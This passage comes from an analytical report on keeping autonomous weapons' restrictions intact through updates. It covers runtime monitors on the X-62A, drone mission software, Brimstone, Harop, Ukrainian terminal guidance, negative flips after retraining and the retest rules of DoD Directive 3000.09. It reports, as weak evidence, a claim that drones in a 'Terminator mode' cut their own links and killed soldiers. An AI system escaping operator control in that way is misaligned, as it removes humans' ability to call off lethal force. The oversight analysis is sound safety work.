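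Auto GCAS also does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That makes sense when a pilot is on board to fly the aircraft. If a munition followed the same rule, a failed position sensor would disable the boundary monitor and let the main software continue. A munition's monitor should treat such a failure as a reason to abort.

### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 in which the US Air Force tests experimental flight software. In 2023, machine-learning agents flew it in simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an announcement from the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

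The Air Force Research Laboratory has flown AI agents on the same aircraft in its Autonomous Air Combat Operations project. A project official said that the X-62A's "safety trip" system was key to speeding up such tests. The team could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. Safety pilots could also disengage the AI, and according to Kohler they never had to during the DARPA dogfights. This suggests that the agents behaved well in those flights, but it does not show what would have happened if they had not. The announcement also does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the surrounding software, so the 100,000 lines do not show that the safety software stayed fixed.

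A later experiment on the same aircraft tested a monitor more directly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. Their monitor, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

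Here k_d is the command the pilot wants, k_b is the backup command, h is a safety margin and β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup in these tests was a level 180-degree turn, which the monitor continually simulated to find how close the aircraft was to the last point from which it could still comply.

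The aircraft never crossed the geographic boundary or the height limits, even when the pilot banked hard towards the boundary. It did exceed its g-limits by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to their simplified model of the aircraft's actuators. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a height limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the monitor. The mathematics is the same whether a human or an AI gives the commands, but these flights tested the monitor only with a human pilot, and an AI might issue sequences of commands that no pilot tried.

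Guardrails handled several limits at once by using the smallest of their margins, with one backup turn that satisfied the boundary and both height limits. Combining limits is harder when each monitor has its own backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might cross a geographic boundary to avoid hitting the ground. A munition with this design could leave its permitted area even if both monitors worked correctly.

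### Combat drones with replaceable mission software

The US Air Force is applying a similar separation to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and safe, while mission software decides how to carry out a pilot's instructions. A government standard defines the connection between them, so one company's mission software can run on another's aircraft.

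General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, flew for more than four hours with Collins mission software in February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A completed a set of tests with Shield AI's Hivemind mission software, switched to Anduril's own Lattice in flight and repeated the tests before landing, according to the magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

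The aim is to update mission software often without endangering the aircraft. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the aircraft's manufacturer still has to check that the mission software works with the aircraft.

This separation does not automatically protect restrictions on the use of force. An Air Force officer described the mission software as "essentially the pilot in the seat". If limits on targets are part of that software, they change whenever it does, while the flight software keeps the aircraft flying. Public accounts do not make clear where such limits are implemented, or whether a separate monitor controls weapon release.

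### Proving that a monitor is correct

Hobbs and colleagues ask of any monitor, "who checks the checker?" One answer is model checking, in which a program examines every combination of conditions that a design can reach. A monitor for version 1 of the hypothetical munition might track three modes (searching, diving and aborting), three yes-or-no facts (authorised, linked and inside the box) and a clock that counts from 0 to 1,800 seconds. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1,801 = 43,224 combinations. Version 2 can re-attack, which adds a fourth mode, climbing away, and raises the total to 57,632.

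A computer can examine that many in seconds. An engineer would use a model checker to prove that no dive ever begins after the clock runs out. If the second dive skips the clock check, the model checker produces a counterexample in which the munition dives in minute 29, climbs away and dives again in minute 34. A tester might never try that sequence. The whole check is easy to run again at this size, so nobody needs to reuse the old proof.

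Engineers can check a monitor's requirements in a similar way before anyone writes the code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) applies a civil aviation software standard. The developers turned 32 detailed requirements into a logical model and used a tool called Alloy to confirm that the requirements did not contradict one another. They then checked them against the system's broader requirements. Alloy searches for counterexamples only up to a chosen size, so the results are strong evidence but not a complete proof.

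Translating a monitor's specification into code can introduce further errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) examines monitors written in Copilot, a language used to generate the aircraft's code. It uses a bisimulation, a proof that two programs match step by step, to compare a monitor's specification with its generated code. One example monitor warns an uncrewed aircraft about traffic. It reports a horizontal violation if another aircraft is already too close or will soon pass too close on its present course. The proof covers that logic, but it would not catch a wrong distance for "too close", because the specification and the code would share the mistake.

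### Proofs about neural networks

Proofs about neural networks are much harder. In an early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to analyse an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. This version used 45 small networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 units that output either zero or their input. With two cases per unit, each network has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex could rule out most of them without examining each one. It could prove, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

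Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The networks can be far larger than those of ACAS Xu. For example, the 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor guide to what the tools can prove, because it is much easier to prove something about tiny changes to one image than about every image a camera might record.

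For image classifiers, the usual question is whether the label stays the same under small changes:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here x is a particular image, x′ is an altered copy, f is the classifier's label and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Such a proof would not have revealed version 2's mistake with the crane lorry. It might even show that the classifier labels the lorry a radar vehicle under every small change of lighting. The ACAS Xu property was more useful because engineers could define "directly ahead" with numbers, which they cannot do for "radar vehicle".

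### Reusing a proof after an update

A proof about a neural network applies only to the exact numerical weights the network had when it was checked, so it no longer applies after retraining. Developers may still be able to reuse part of the proof. If retraining changed only the last few layers, any limits they proved for the outputs of the earlier layers remain valid, and the new proof can start from there.

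If every layer has changed, developers can try to prove that the new model stays close to the old one. Suppose they have shown that version 1 gives no image in a certain set a score above 0.70, and that the munition needs 0.90 to dive. If they can also prove that version 2's score differs from version 1's by at most 0.15 anywhere in that set, then version 2 cannot score above 0.85 and the result carries over. In general, the proof carries over if

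m + δ < t,

where m is the highest score proved for the old model, δ is the largest difference between the models and t is the threshold. The method fails if retraining has changed the model a lot. The crane lorry went from 0.40 to 0.93, so for any set that contains it, δ is at least 0.53, and 0.70 + 0.53 is well over the threshold.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how to prove properties of a whole system from contracts between its components. Each contract states what a component guarantees, given certain assumptions about its inputs. If a developer replaces one component and proves that the new one meets the old contract, the proofs for the others remain valid. Suppose the boundary monitor's contract assumes a position error of no more than 20 metres. A new navigation unit with an error of up to 30 metres would break that contract even if its own software were flawless. A reviewer comparing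 two versions therefore needs the list of contracts as well as the code.

### What a monitor cannot measure

A monitor can enforce a boundary, a speed limit or a deadline because instruments measure position, speed and time, and a designer can write the restriction as an inequality. No instrument can measure whether a person is a civilian. Civilian status in law depends largely on a person's role and conduct, and two people who look the same from the air may differ in both. To check it, the monitor would need its own perception model, which would have the same verification problems as the classifier it was supposed to supervise.

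The problem is simpler for cars. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) draws on "perception simplex", an earlier design for avoiding collisions when a vehicle's obstacle detector fails. An obstacle takes up space, so a ranging sensor can detect it without identifying it. Detection is enough to make a car brake, but it would not establish whether an object is a lawful target for a munition.

A second classifier could still help if it made different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example with 200 trucks per radar vehicle, only about 47% of the accepted objects were radar vehicles. Suppose the munition dives only if a second classifier agrees, and that classifier confirms 90% of the radar vehicles that the first one accepts. If it confirms 0.5% of the wrongly accepted trucks, radar vehicles make up over 99% of the objects that both accept. If it confirms 60% of those trucks, because both classifiers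 learned from similar images, the share is only about 57%. Developers would have to measure how often the two classifiers make the same mistakes again whenever they retrained either one.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime monitors partly because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components "remains out of reach". It also lists uncertain perception as one reason why some risk remains after design and testing. A monitor can reduce that risk for civilians only indirectly, by enforcing limits it can measure. For example, it could keep the munition inside an area that planners believe is empty of civilians, or count dives and require a new authorisation for each one. The first limit is only as reliable as the planners' information, which may be hours old when the munition arrives.

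## How restrictions change from one version to the next

Developers and commanders sometimes change a weapon's restrictions on purpose. A restriction can also stop working because of a change made for another reason, and engineers call this failure a regression. Release notes usually record deliberate changes, but they cannot list a regression that nobody has noticed. Both deliberate changes and regressions can begin in the code, the settings, the trained model, the hardware or the weapon's surroundings.

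| What changes | Deliberate change | Accidental change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Developers add a re-attack mode | A new start-up sequence lets the munition dive before it has loaded its boundary |
| Settings | A commander extends the time limit from 30 to 45 minutes | An update resets the minimum confidence score from 0.90 to a factory value of 0.50 |
| Trained model | Developers add missile launchers as a second target class | The retrained classifier starts to accept lorries with folded cranes |
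| Hardware | A larger battery allows a longer search | A replacement camera renders colours differently and shifts the classifier's scores |
| Surroundings | Commanders move the munition from a desert to a city | Refugees' trucks fill a road that was empty when planners drew the box |

Changes in the surroundings are the easiest to miss because they leave every file on the munition the same, so comparing versions would not reveal them. In the earlier example, extra civilian trucks on the road were enough to reduce real radar vehicles to less than half of the accepted objects.

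### Brimstone

Brimstone is a British air-launched missile that entered service in March 2005, according to Army Technology. Its radar seeker was meant to find tanks without help from the crew. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on radar, and that the rules made the missile unusable.

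The Royal Air Force (RAF) issued an urgent requirement for a second way to guide the Brimstone missile, in 2007 according to CSIS and in May 2008 according to Army Technology. The manufacturer, MBDA, fitted a laser seeker alongside the radar and improved the software. An operator could now hold a laser on the chosen target while the missile homed in on the reflection. This dual-mode version entered service in 2008, according to Defense Media Network, and the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009.

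The upgrade kept the autonomous mode. MBDA (2018) advertised operator control as a way to "meet restrictive rules of engagement" and listed fire-and-forget as mode 3 of the same missile. A later datasheet, MBDA (2025), still listed it as mode 3. RAF crews used the radar to guide a salvo for the first time in the 2011 Libya campaign, after NATO had found a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha. They fired about two dozen missiles, each at a separate target, and saw seven or eight vehicles on fire.

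The restriction on autonomous targeting was therefore in British orders, since the missile itself could attack with or without an operator designating the target. An inspector who examined a dual-mode Brimstone in Afghanistan would have found the laser seeker and might have concluded that the missile needed an operator. The Libyan salvo would have shown that this was wrong, even though the missile had apparently not changed.

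Britain later split an upgrade of its Brimstone missile into a hardware part and a software part. Hughes, in *UK MoD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade*, reports that Brimstone 3A kept the old seeker but received a new autopilot and a battery that lasts 30% longer in an engagement. Battery life can be an unwritten limit on how long a weapon searches, so a change like this could extend the search even if no targeting code changed. Brimstone 3B is a £197 million software upgrade. The Ministry of Defence placed the contract in April 2020 without a formal announcement. Its published equipment plan mentions the programme, so outsiders could learn that new software was coming, but not whether it would alter any restriction.

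### Harpy and Harop

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition that searches for radar emissions and attacks their source without an operator. Its successor, Harop, has a camera instead. According to FlightGlobal, an operator uses a satellite link to select targets while the munition circles. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) also describes a "man in the loop" replacing fully autonomous guidance. IAI (2025) says in its Harop brochure that the operator can also abort an attack.

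Harop did not replace Harpy, however. In a brochure from the same month, IAI (2025) still offers a newer Harpy as a "fully autonomous" weapon. Operators have more control over Harop than over Harpy, but a state that buys Harop may own both.

Lappin reports in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that a later model, the Mini Harpy, combines the two approaches. IAI's product page for a munition with both kinds of seeker lists "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option", along with the ability to abort and re-attack. It is unclear whether the customer chooses the option at purchase or the crew does before launch. If the crew chooses, two munitions with identical software could operate under very different degrees of human control.

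### Terminal guidance on drones in Ukraine

Dual-mode Brimstone and Harop gave operators more control. Many drone makers in Ukraine have given operators less control because Russian jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. The most common small attack drones are "first-person view" (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera, so the attack usually fails if the video is lost.

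With terminal guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works, and software keeps the drone heading for it if the link drops. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls this fairly standard on FPV drones. TAF Drones, a manufacturer, says its module tracks stationary targets from up to 500 metres away. According to Kyiv Post, the company told customers that the drone then strikes without the pilot.

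For the hypothetical munition, this would change the rule for a lost link from "abort" to "continue". Most FPV drones never had a rule for a lost link, but jamming had the same effect as an abort rule because it stopped the attack. Terminal guidance lets the attack continue despite jamming. The drone would still be semi-autonomous under the US definitions, since a person chose the target, but once the link is lost the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. If that happens 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 25 metres per second would be out of the pilot's control for 20 seconds before impact.

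Militaries have a strong reason to accept this. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a terminal guidance module, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, though this is a seller's preliminary figure. His software can recognise a target that passes through shadow or behind trees, where a simpler tracker would lose it. This probably creates a new risk, because software searching for a lost vehicle may find a similar one nearby instead. According to RBC-Ukraine, the module has three modes, from manual tracking to a neural network for armoured targets, so the amount of control also depends on which mode is selected.

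Sources conflict on how autonomous Ukraine's Hornet drone is. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert at Janes who says that Ukraine sends Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto targets "as they find them". A former drone operator, now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that Hornet's software is a target lock for when the signal drops. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays his interview with the explanation that people still largely choose the targets. Both accounts could be true if crews use the drone in different ways, but only the first describes an autonomous weapon.

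In the most extreme claim, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that ten drones in a "Terminator mode" cut their own communications and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. His word alone is weak evidence, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

There is much better evidence that AI guidance has spread. The Ukrainian defence ministry says AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The figure does not show how many of those drones chose their own targets. The ministry has also run trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres and then detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres. This is harder for the software than following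 an object a pilot has already selected.

### How often the drones change

Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, commandant of the RAF's Air and Space Warfare Centre, told Breaking Defense that a developer who releases version 1.1 of a system for the war in Ukraine has eight weeks to produce version 1.2. A Ukrainian reserve officer told the publication that any drone he showed would be obsolete within two months. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles that now take weeks or even days. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Russia works at a similar pace on its Geran attack drones.

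These are informed estimates, and nobody has published a log of releases. Crawford was talking about electronic warfare, so many of the updates probably change radios and navigation rather than targeting. Those updates can still affect a restriction that depends on a radio link or a position estimate.

An eight-week cycle means six or seven versions a year. If each update had an independent 5% chance of breaking some restraint, the chance of at least one break in six updates would be

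1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

The 5% figure is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why a test that seems adequate for one release may not be adequate for a year of releases.

Developers can also change old drones without replacing them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms that sell software modules for target recognition and the final approach to the target, which work on several types of drone. Two drones that look the same may therefore behave differently when they lose the link to their operators.

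The US also wants to adapt quickly. Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Hegseth set up in September 2026, would let regional commanders choose their own mix of autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk. This would create more combinations, and so more versions to check.

### US targeting doctrine

Written orders have also loosened, at least in the future practice they describe. The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to AI initiating them under human monitoring. According to the Bloomberg story that NDTV published, the doctrine also states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine is separate from the US autonomy directive, whose successive editions set the approval rules for individual weapons.

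The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns a possible future rather than present practice. But in the statement the Pentagon did not specify which decisions are critical or promise that the practice will continue.

The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them. It has new material on reducing civilian harm. The passage on who initiates an action clearly loosens the restrictions, but calling the whole revision a loosening would go too far.

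Outsiders can hardly check the change themselves, because the new edition is unclassified but unpublished, and the last public one is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Bloomberg reports another revision in September 2024, so comparing the 2018 text with the quotations from 2026 would not show which revision introduced a given difference. The wording matters beyond the joint staff because the services follow it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), for example, lists a targeting publication that incorporates updates from the joint one.

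### A better average with 50 new errors

The changes described so far were all deliberate, but retraining can weaken a restriction unintentionally, even when the new model scores better overall.

Suppose a developer tests the munition's old and new classifiers on the same 10,000 images of things the munition must not attack. The old classifier makes 100 false engagements and the new one makes 80, but 50 of those 80 are new errors, on images that the old classifier handled correctly. The table shows all the outcomes.

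| | New model holds fire | New model attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model holds fire | 9,850 | 50 | 9,900 |
| Old model attacks | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

The new model corrected 70 of the old errors and added 50, so the total fell by 20. An update that corrected 20 and added none would have the same score. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates to software that detects malicious apps. Both change overall performance by the same amount, but one breaks 1 case in 10 and the other breaks 3 in 10.

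A commander might still prefer the new model. If the images are representative and the fall from 100 errors to 80 is not due to chance, the new model will attack fewer forbidden objects, and keeping the old one would leave in place 70 errors that the update corrects.

The argument against fielding the new model straight away is that crews have learned to work around the old one's errors. Planners who know that the old model mistakes water tankers for radar vehicles can draw the box to avoid a depot, but nobody has had time to learn the 50 new errors. The type of object also matters. Misidentifying 50 ambulances would be much worse than misidentifying 50 abandoned tractors, though the total would be 80 errors either way. A developer therefore has to compare the two models image by image to see what changed.

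### Why retraining causes new errors

Training reduces a model's average error. Many different sets of internal numbers give about the same average error, but the resulting models fail on different images. The set a developer ends up with depends partly on chance, such as the random values that training starts from. Ordinary training does not reward a new model for keeping the old one's correct answers.

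*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements went each way, replacing one network with the other would leave accuracy unchanged but cause errors on 5.2% of the images that the old network got right. Starting the new model from the old one's weights did not prevent new errors.

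They called a new error a "negative flip" and defined the rate as

NFR = (images the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all images).

In the munition example, this is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. To compare models with different accuracy, Yan and colleagues divide the rate by what they would expect if the two models made mistakes independently:

relative NFR = NFR / ((1 − E_old) · E_new),

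where E_old and E_new are the two error rates. For the munition, that is 0.005 / (0.99 × 0.008), or about 63%. Yan and colleagues found about 30% when they trained a smaller network twice. At that ratio the munition's update would have caused about 24 new errors, so 50 is a pessimistic figure, although photographs in 1,000 categories are a poor guide to a decision about whether to attack.

New target classes make the problem worse. A classifier scores each class and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. More classes mean more competing scores and smaller margins. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, found that adding classes to an ImageNet model caused new errors on 9.15% of images from the old classes. They also warn that confident predictions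 can flip, so a high confidence threshold is not a complete defence. If developers taught the munition to recognise missile launchers, they would have to test it on radar vehicles and civilian trucks again.

An update can also make a classifier easier to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the old model correctly classifies an input altered to fool it, but the new model does not. Tests on ordinary images would not reveal this weakness, but an enemy might expose it by using paint and decoys.

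### Reducing new errors

Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's output moves away from the old one's. Each training image has the weight

α + β · (1 if the old model was right, 0 if it was wrong).

With α = 1 and β = 5, training pulls the new model towards the old one six times as strongly on examples the old model got right. These settings cut the new-error rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. With β = 20, the new-error rate was 6.94%, so the benefit disappeared. Averaging 16 networks in each version reduced the new-error rate to 1.70%, but a small drone may not have the computing power to run that many.

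Ricci and colleagues handicap the old classes during training, which forces the model to learn wider margins for them. They also use distillation from two models. Together, these methods reduced new errors from 9.15% to about 6%, which would still be far too many for a weapon if the errors were false engagements.

It would help to know in advance which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in language model updates and found none that worked across all tasks and updates (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*). They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one had right.

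Unlike most software, a weapon can do nothing when its models disagree, so developers could keep the old model on board as the second classifier that must agree before a dive. In the example, false engagements would fall to the 30 that the models share, and none would be new. But the weapon would miss more targets. If each model detects 90% of radar vehicles, the two together could accept as few as 80%.

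*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a related approach to software that answers questions about images. It keeps a single answering model and adds a veto, with a threshold set to limit how many correct answers are lost. A veto added to an unchanged classifier cannot cause a new false engagement because it can only stop attacks. Developers could therefore test it for false engagements much less than they would a retrained classifier, but they would still have to check how many lawful targets it rejects.

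## Testing a new version before release

Directive 3000.09 contains the main US rules on when an update, such as a retrained classifier, needs more testing and when senior officials must approve the weapon again. A new version may need more testing but not a new approval.

### The retest rules of 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), both set retest rules for changes made after initial operational test and evaluation, a trial in which typical users operate the finished weapon in realistic conditions. These changes must go through verification, validation and testing to confirm that they have not degraded "critical safety features", though the details differ between the two editions.

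| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Software test | "A regression test" | "Best-available DoD means and methods" |
| Automation | Automated regression tools whenever feasible | Automated tools, such as modelling and simulation, whenever feasible |
| What the test must identify | New operating states and changes in the state-transition matrix | New operating states and "other relevant changes" |
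| New or revised states | "Integrated" testing of each one | "Appropriate and tailored" testing of each one, as the test director directs |
| Changed state-transition matrix | May require a new operational test of the whole weapon, as the test director directs | The same |
| Monitoring | No rule in the test section | The weapon's owner watches for changes that call for more testing |

A regression test repeats old tests on a new version. The 2012 glossary lists "configuration changes" among the possible causes of a regression, so lowering a confidence threshold would clearly have called for a test. In 2023 the Pentagon removed the term regression testing from the test rules and the glossary. The rules still cover "any further changes to the system", but a developer could argue that a crew doesn't change the system by loading a new threshold into it.

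The looser wording, "best-available", also has an advantage because it gives officials grounds to demand more than a regression test, such as a proof or an image-by-image comparison of two classifiers. A regression test can only repeat checks that testers thought of before. But an auditor can establish whether a team ran a regression test much more easily than whether its methods were the best available.

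The test director in the table is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees the Pentagon's operational trials. The 2012 text required testing for every new state and let the director decide only whether the whole weapon needed another trial. In the 2023 text, the phrase "as directed by the DOT&E" applies both to testing new states and to repeating the trial of the whole weapon.

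The 2023 edition is stricter about monitoring. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the design or the operating environment that require more tests. This monitoring could detect a change such as the refugees' trucks in the earlier example.

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is a fair description of its effect on the basic duty to retest, which also remained in place after an earlier amendment in 2017, when the Department of Defense made only administrative changes.

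Neither edition defines a critical safety feature. The munition's area boundary would surely count, but a developer might class the minimum confidence score as a performance setting and leave it out of the retest. The rule also begins after initial operational testing, so read literally it does not cover a weapon that troops receive before that test, though the general requirement for rigorous testing would still apply.

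### From 49 state pairs to 64

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The state-transition matrix is the table of those states and the permitted moves between them. Suppose version 1 of the hypothetical munition has seven states. In the Check state, the munition compares a possible target with all its restrictions, including the box and the 30-minute limit. Version 2 adds an eighth state, Re-attack, in which the munition climbs away from a failed dive.

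| From | Version 1 may move to | Version 2 may also move to |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Transit | |
| Transit | Search, Abort | |
| Search | Check, Abort | |
| Check | Search, Dive, Abort | |
| Dive | Abort, Ended | Re-attack |
| Abort | Ended | |
| Ended | Nothing | |
| Re-attack | (does not exist) | Search, Dive, Abort |

Seven states give 7 × 7 = 49 ordered pairs, including the seven in which the munition stays in the same state. Testers have to confirm that version 1 can make the 11 moves in the table and cannot make the 31 that are missing from it. Version 2 has 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. The 15 extra pairs are seven moves into Re-attack, seven moves out of it, and one for staying there. In general, adding a state to a system with n states adds

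(n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1

pairs. Version 2 permits five of its 15 new pairs and forbids ten. The forbidden ones need tests too, because a move from Abort to Re-attack, for example, would let the munition resume its attack after an operator had called it off.

The designers have permitted a move from Re-attack straight to Dive, so that the munition need not search again for a vehicle it can still see. A tester who checks all 64 pairs will find that the software matches the matrix exactly. The fault appears only in a longer sequence:

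Search → Check → Dive → Re-attack → Dive.

As in the earlier model-checking example, the munition could dive in minute 29 and again in minute 34, because it does not check its clock or position against the limits after the first dive. If it followed the vehicle across the boundary while climbing, the second dive could also begin 400 metres outside the box.

A path check finds such sequences. The rule to prove is that the munition always passes through Check between one dive and the next. A program can test it as follows:

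1. It deletes Check from the matrix, along with every move into or out of it.
2. It starts at Dive and lists every state the munition can reach in one move, which gives Abort, Ended and Re-attack.
3. It does the same from each state on the list. From Re-attack, the munition can reach Search, Abort and Dive.
4. Dive is now on the list, so the munition can dive twice without a check in between. The program reports the path.

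For version 1, the same search reaches only Abort and Ended. A search from Stored shows that in both versions the first dive always follows a check. Testers could never try every sequence, because the munition can go back and forth between Search and Check any number of times, but the program needs to examine each state only once.

If the designers delete the direct move from Re-attack to Dive, the munition has to go through Search and Check again, and the path check finds no fault. But the 30 minutes could still run out between Check and Dive. A model checker that also tracks the clock would catch this.

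The number of states depends on how developers describe the weapon. If each state also records whether the munition is inside the box and within its time limit, version 1 has 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 states and 784 pairs, while version 2 has 32 states and 1,024 pairs. A developer could also treat the climb as part of Dive and report no new state. The directive's definition allows all of these descriptions, so whether the re-attack mode triggers the extra tests may depend on which one the developer chooses. Retraining the classifier adds no state under any of these descriptions, so the rules on states would not help find the 50 new errors in the earlier example.

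### When retraining needs a new senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks by missiles or drones. The retest rules still apply to exempt weapons.

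The Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons had no rule on when a modified version of an approved weapon needed a second approval. In CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen asked whether every retraining would require another senior review. Developers retrain models to keep up with a changing battlefield, and Allen warned that a full review each time could make a formidable barrier insurmountable. He also wrote that no part of the department had yet tried to take a weapon through the process.

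Allen proposed that the reviewers approve the process for producing new training data and the tests for each update. They would also list in advance which new features would trigger another review. He compared this to how regulators handle software updates in cars.

The 2023 edition partly settled when a changed weapon needs a new review. Routine retraining does not automatically trigger one, because the changed algorithm has to "substantially differ" from the approved one. Another rule supports this reading. It requires tests before fielding to show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which would make little sense if three senior officials had to review every correction first.

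But the text does not mention retraining, and whether the first approval covers a retrained model depends largely on how broadly the reviewers wrote it. Approval of a process, as Allen proposed, could cover many retrained models, while approval of one particular classifier might cover none. Public sources do not show the wording of any such approval.

Applied to the munition, the 2023 rules give clear answers for some changes but not for others.

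| Change to the munition | More testing | New senior review, if it has already had one |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Yes | Only if the algorithm differs enough to fall outside the earlier approval |
| Higher speed | Yes | Probably not, because speed is not among the listed triggers |
| Re-attack mode | Yes, including tests of the new state if the test director orders them | Arguable, because the algorithm can now order a second dive |
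| New boundary file | Unclear, because crews load one for each mission | Only if it takes the munition into a substantially different environment |

The service that owns the weapon first decides whether to submit the new version for review. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice but does not have to. The Department of Defense requires a service to document why it treats a weapon as exempt from the senior review, but the directive does not require it to document why it decides that an old approval covers a retrained model.

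In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the retest rules, which are in a different section of the directive, so the law would still require the tests for an urgent release.

Approving a process would save the reviewers a great deal of time. The danger is that a process can pass a series of small changes that add up to a large one. Suppose it allows the share of civilian trucks that the classifier wrongly accepts to rise by up to 0.05 percentage points per release. After ten releases, the share could go from 0.5% to 1.0% without any version failing. With 200 trucks for every radar vehicle, the proportion of accepted objects that really are radar vehicles would fall from 47% to

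0.9 / (0.9 + 200 × 0.01) ≈ 31%.

A developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that senior officials approved.

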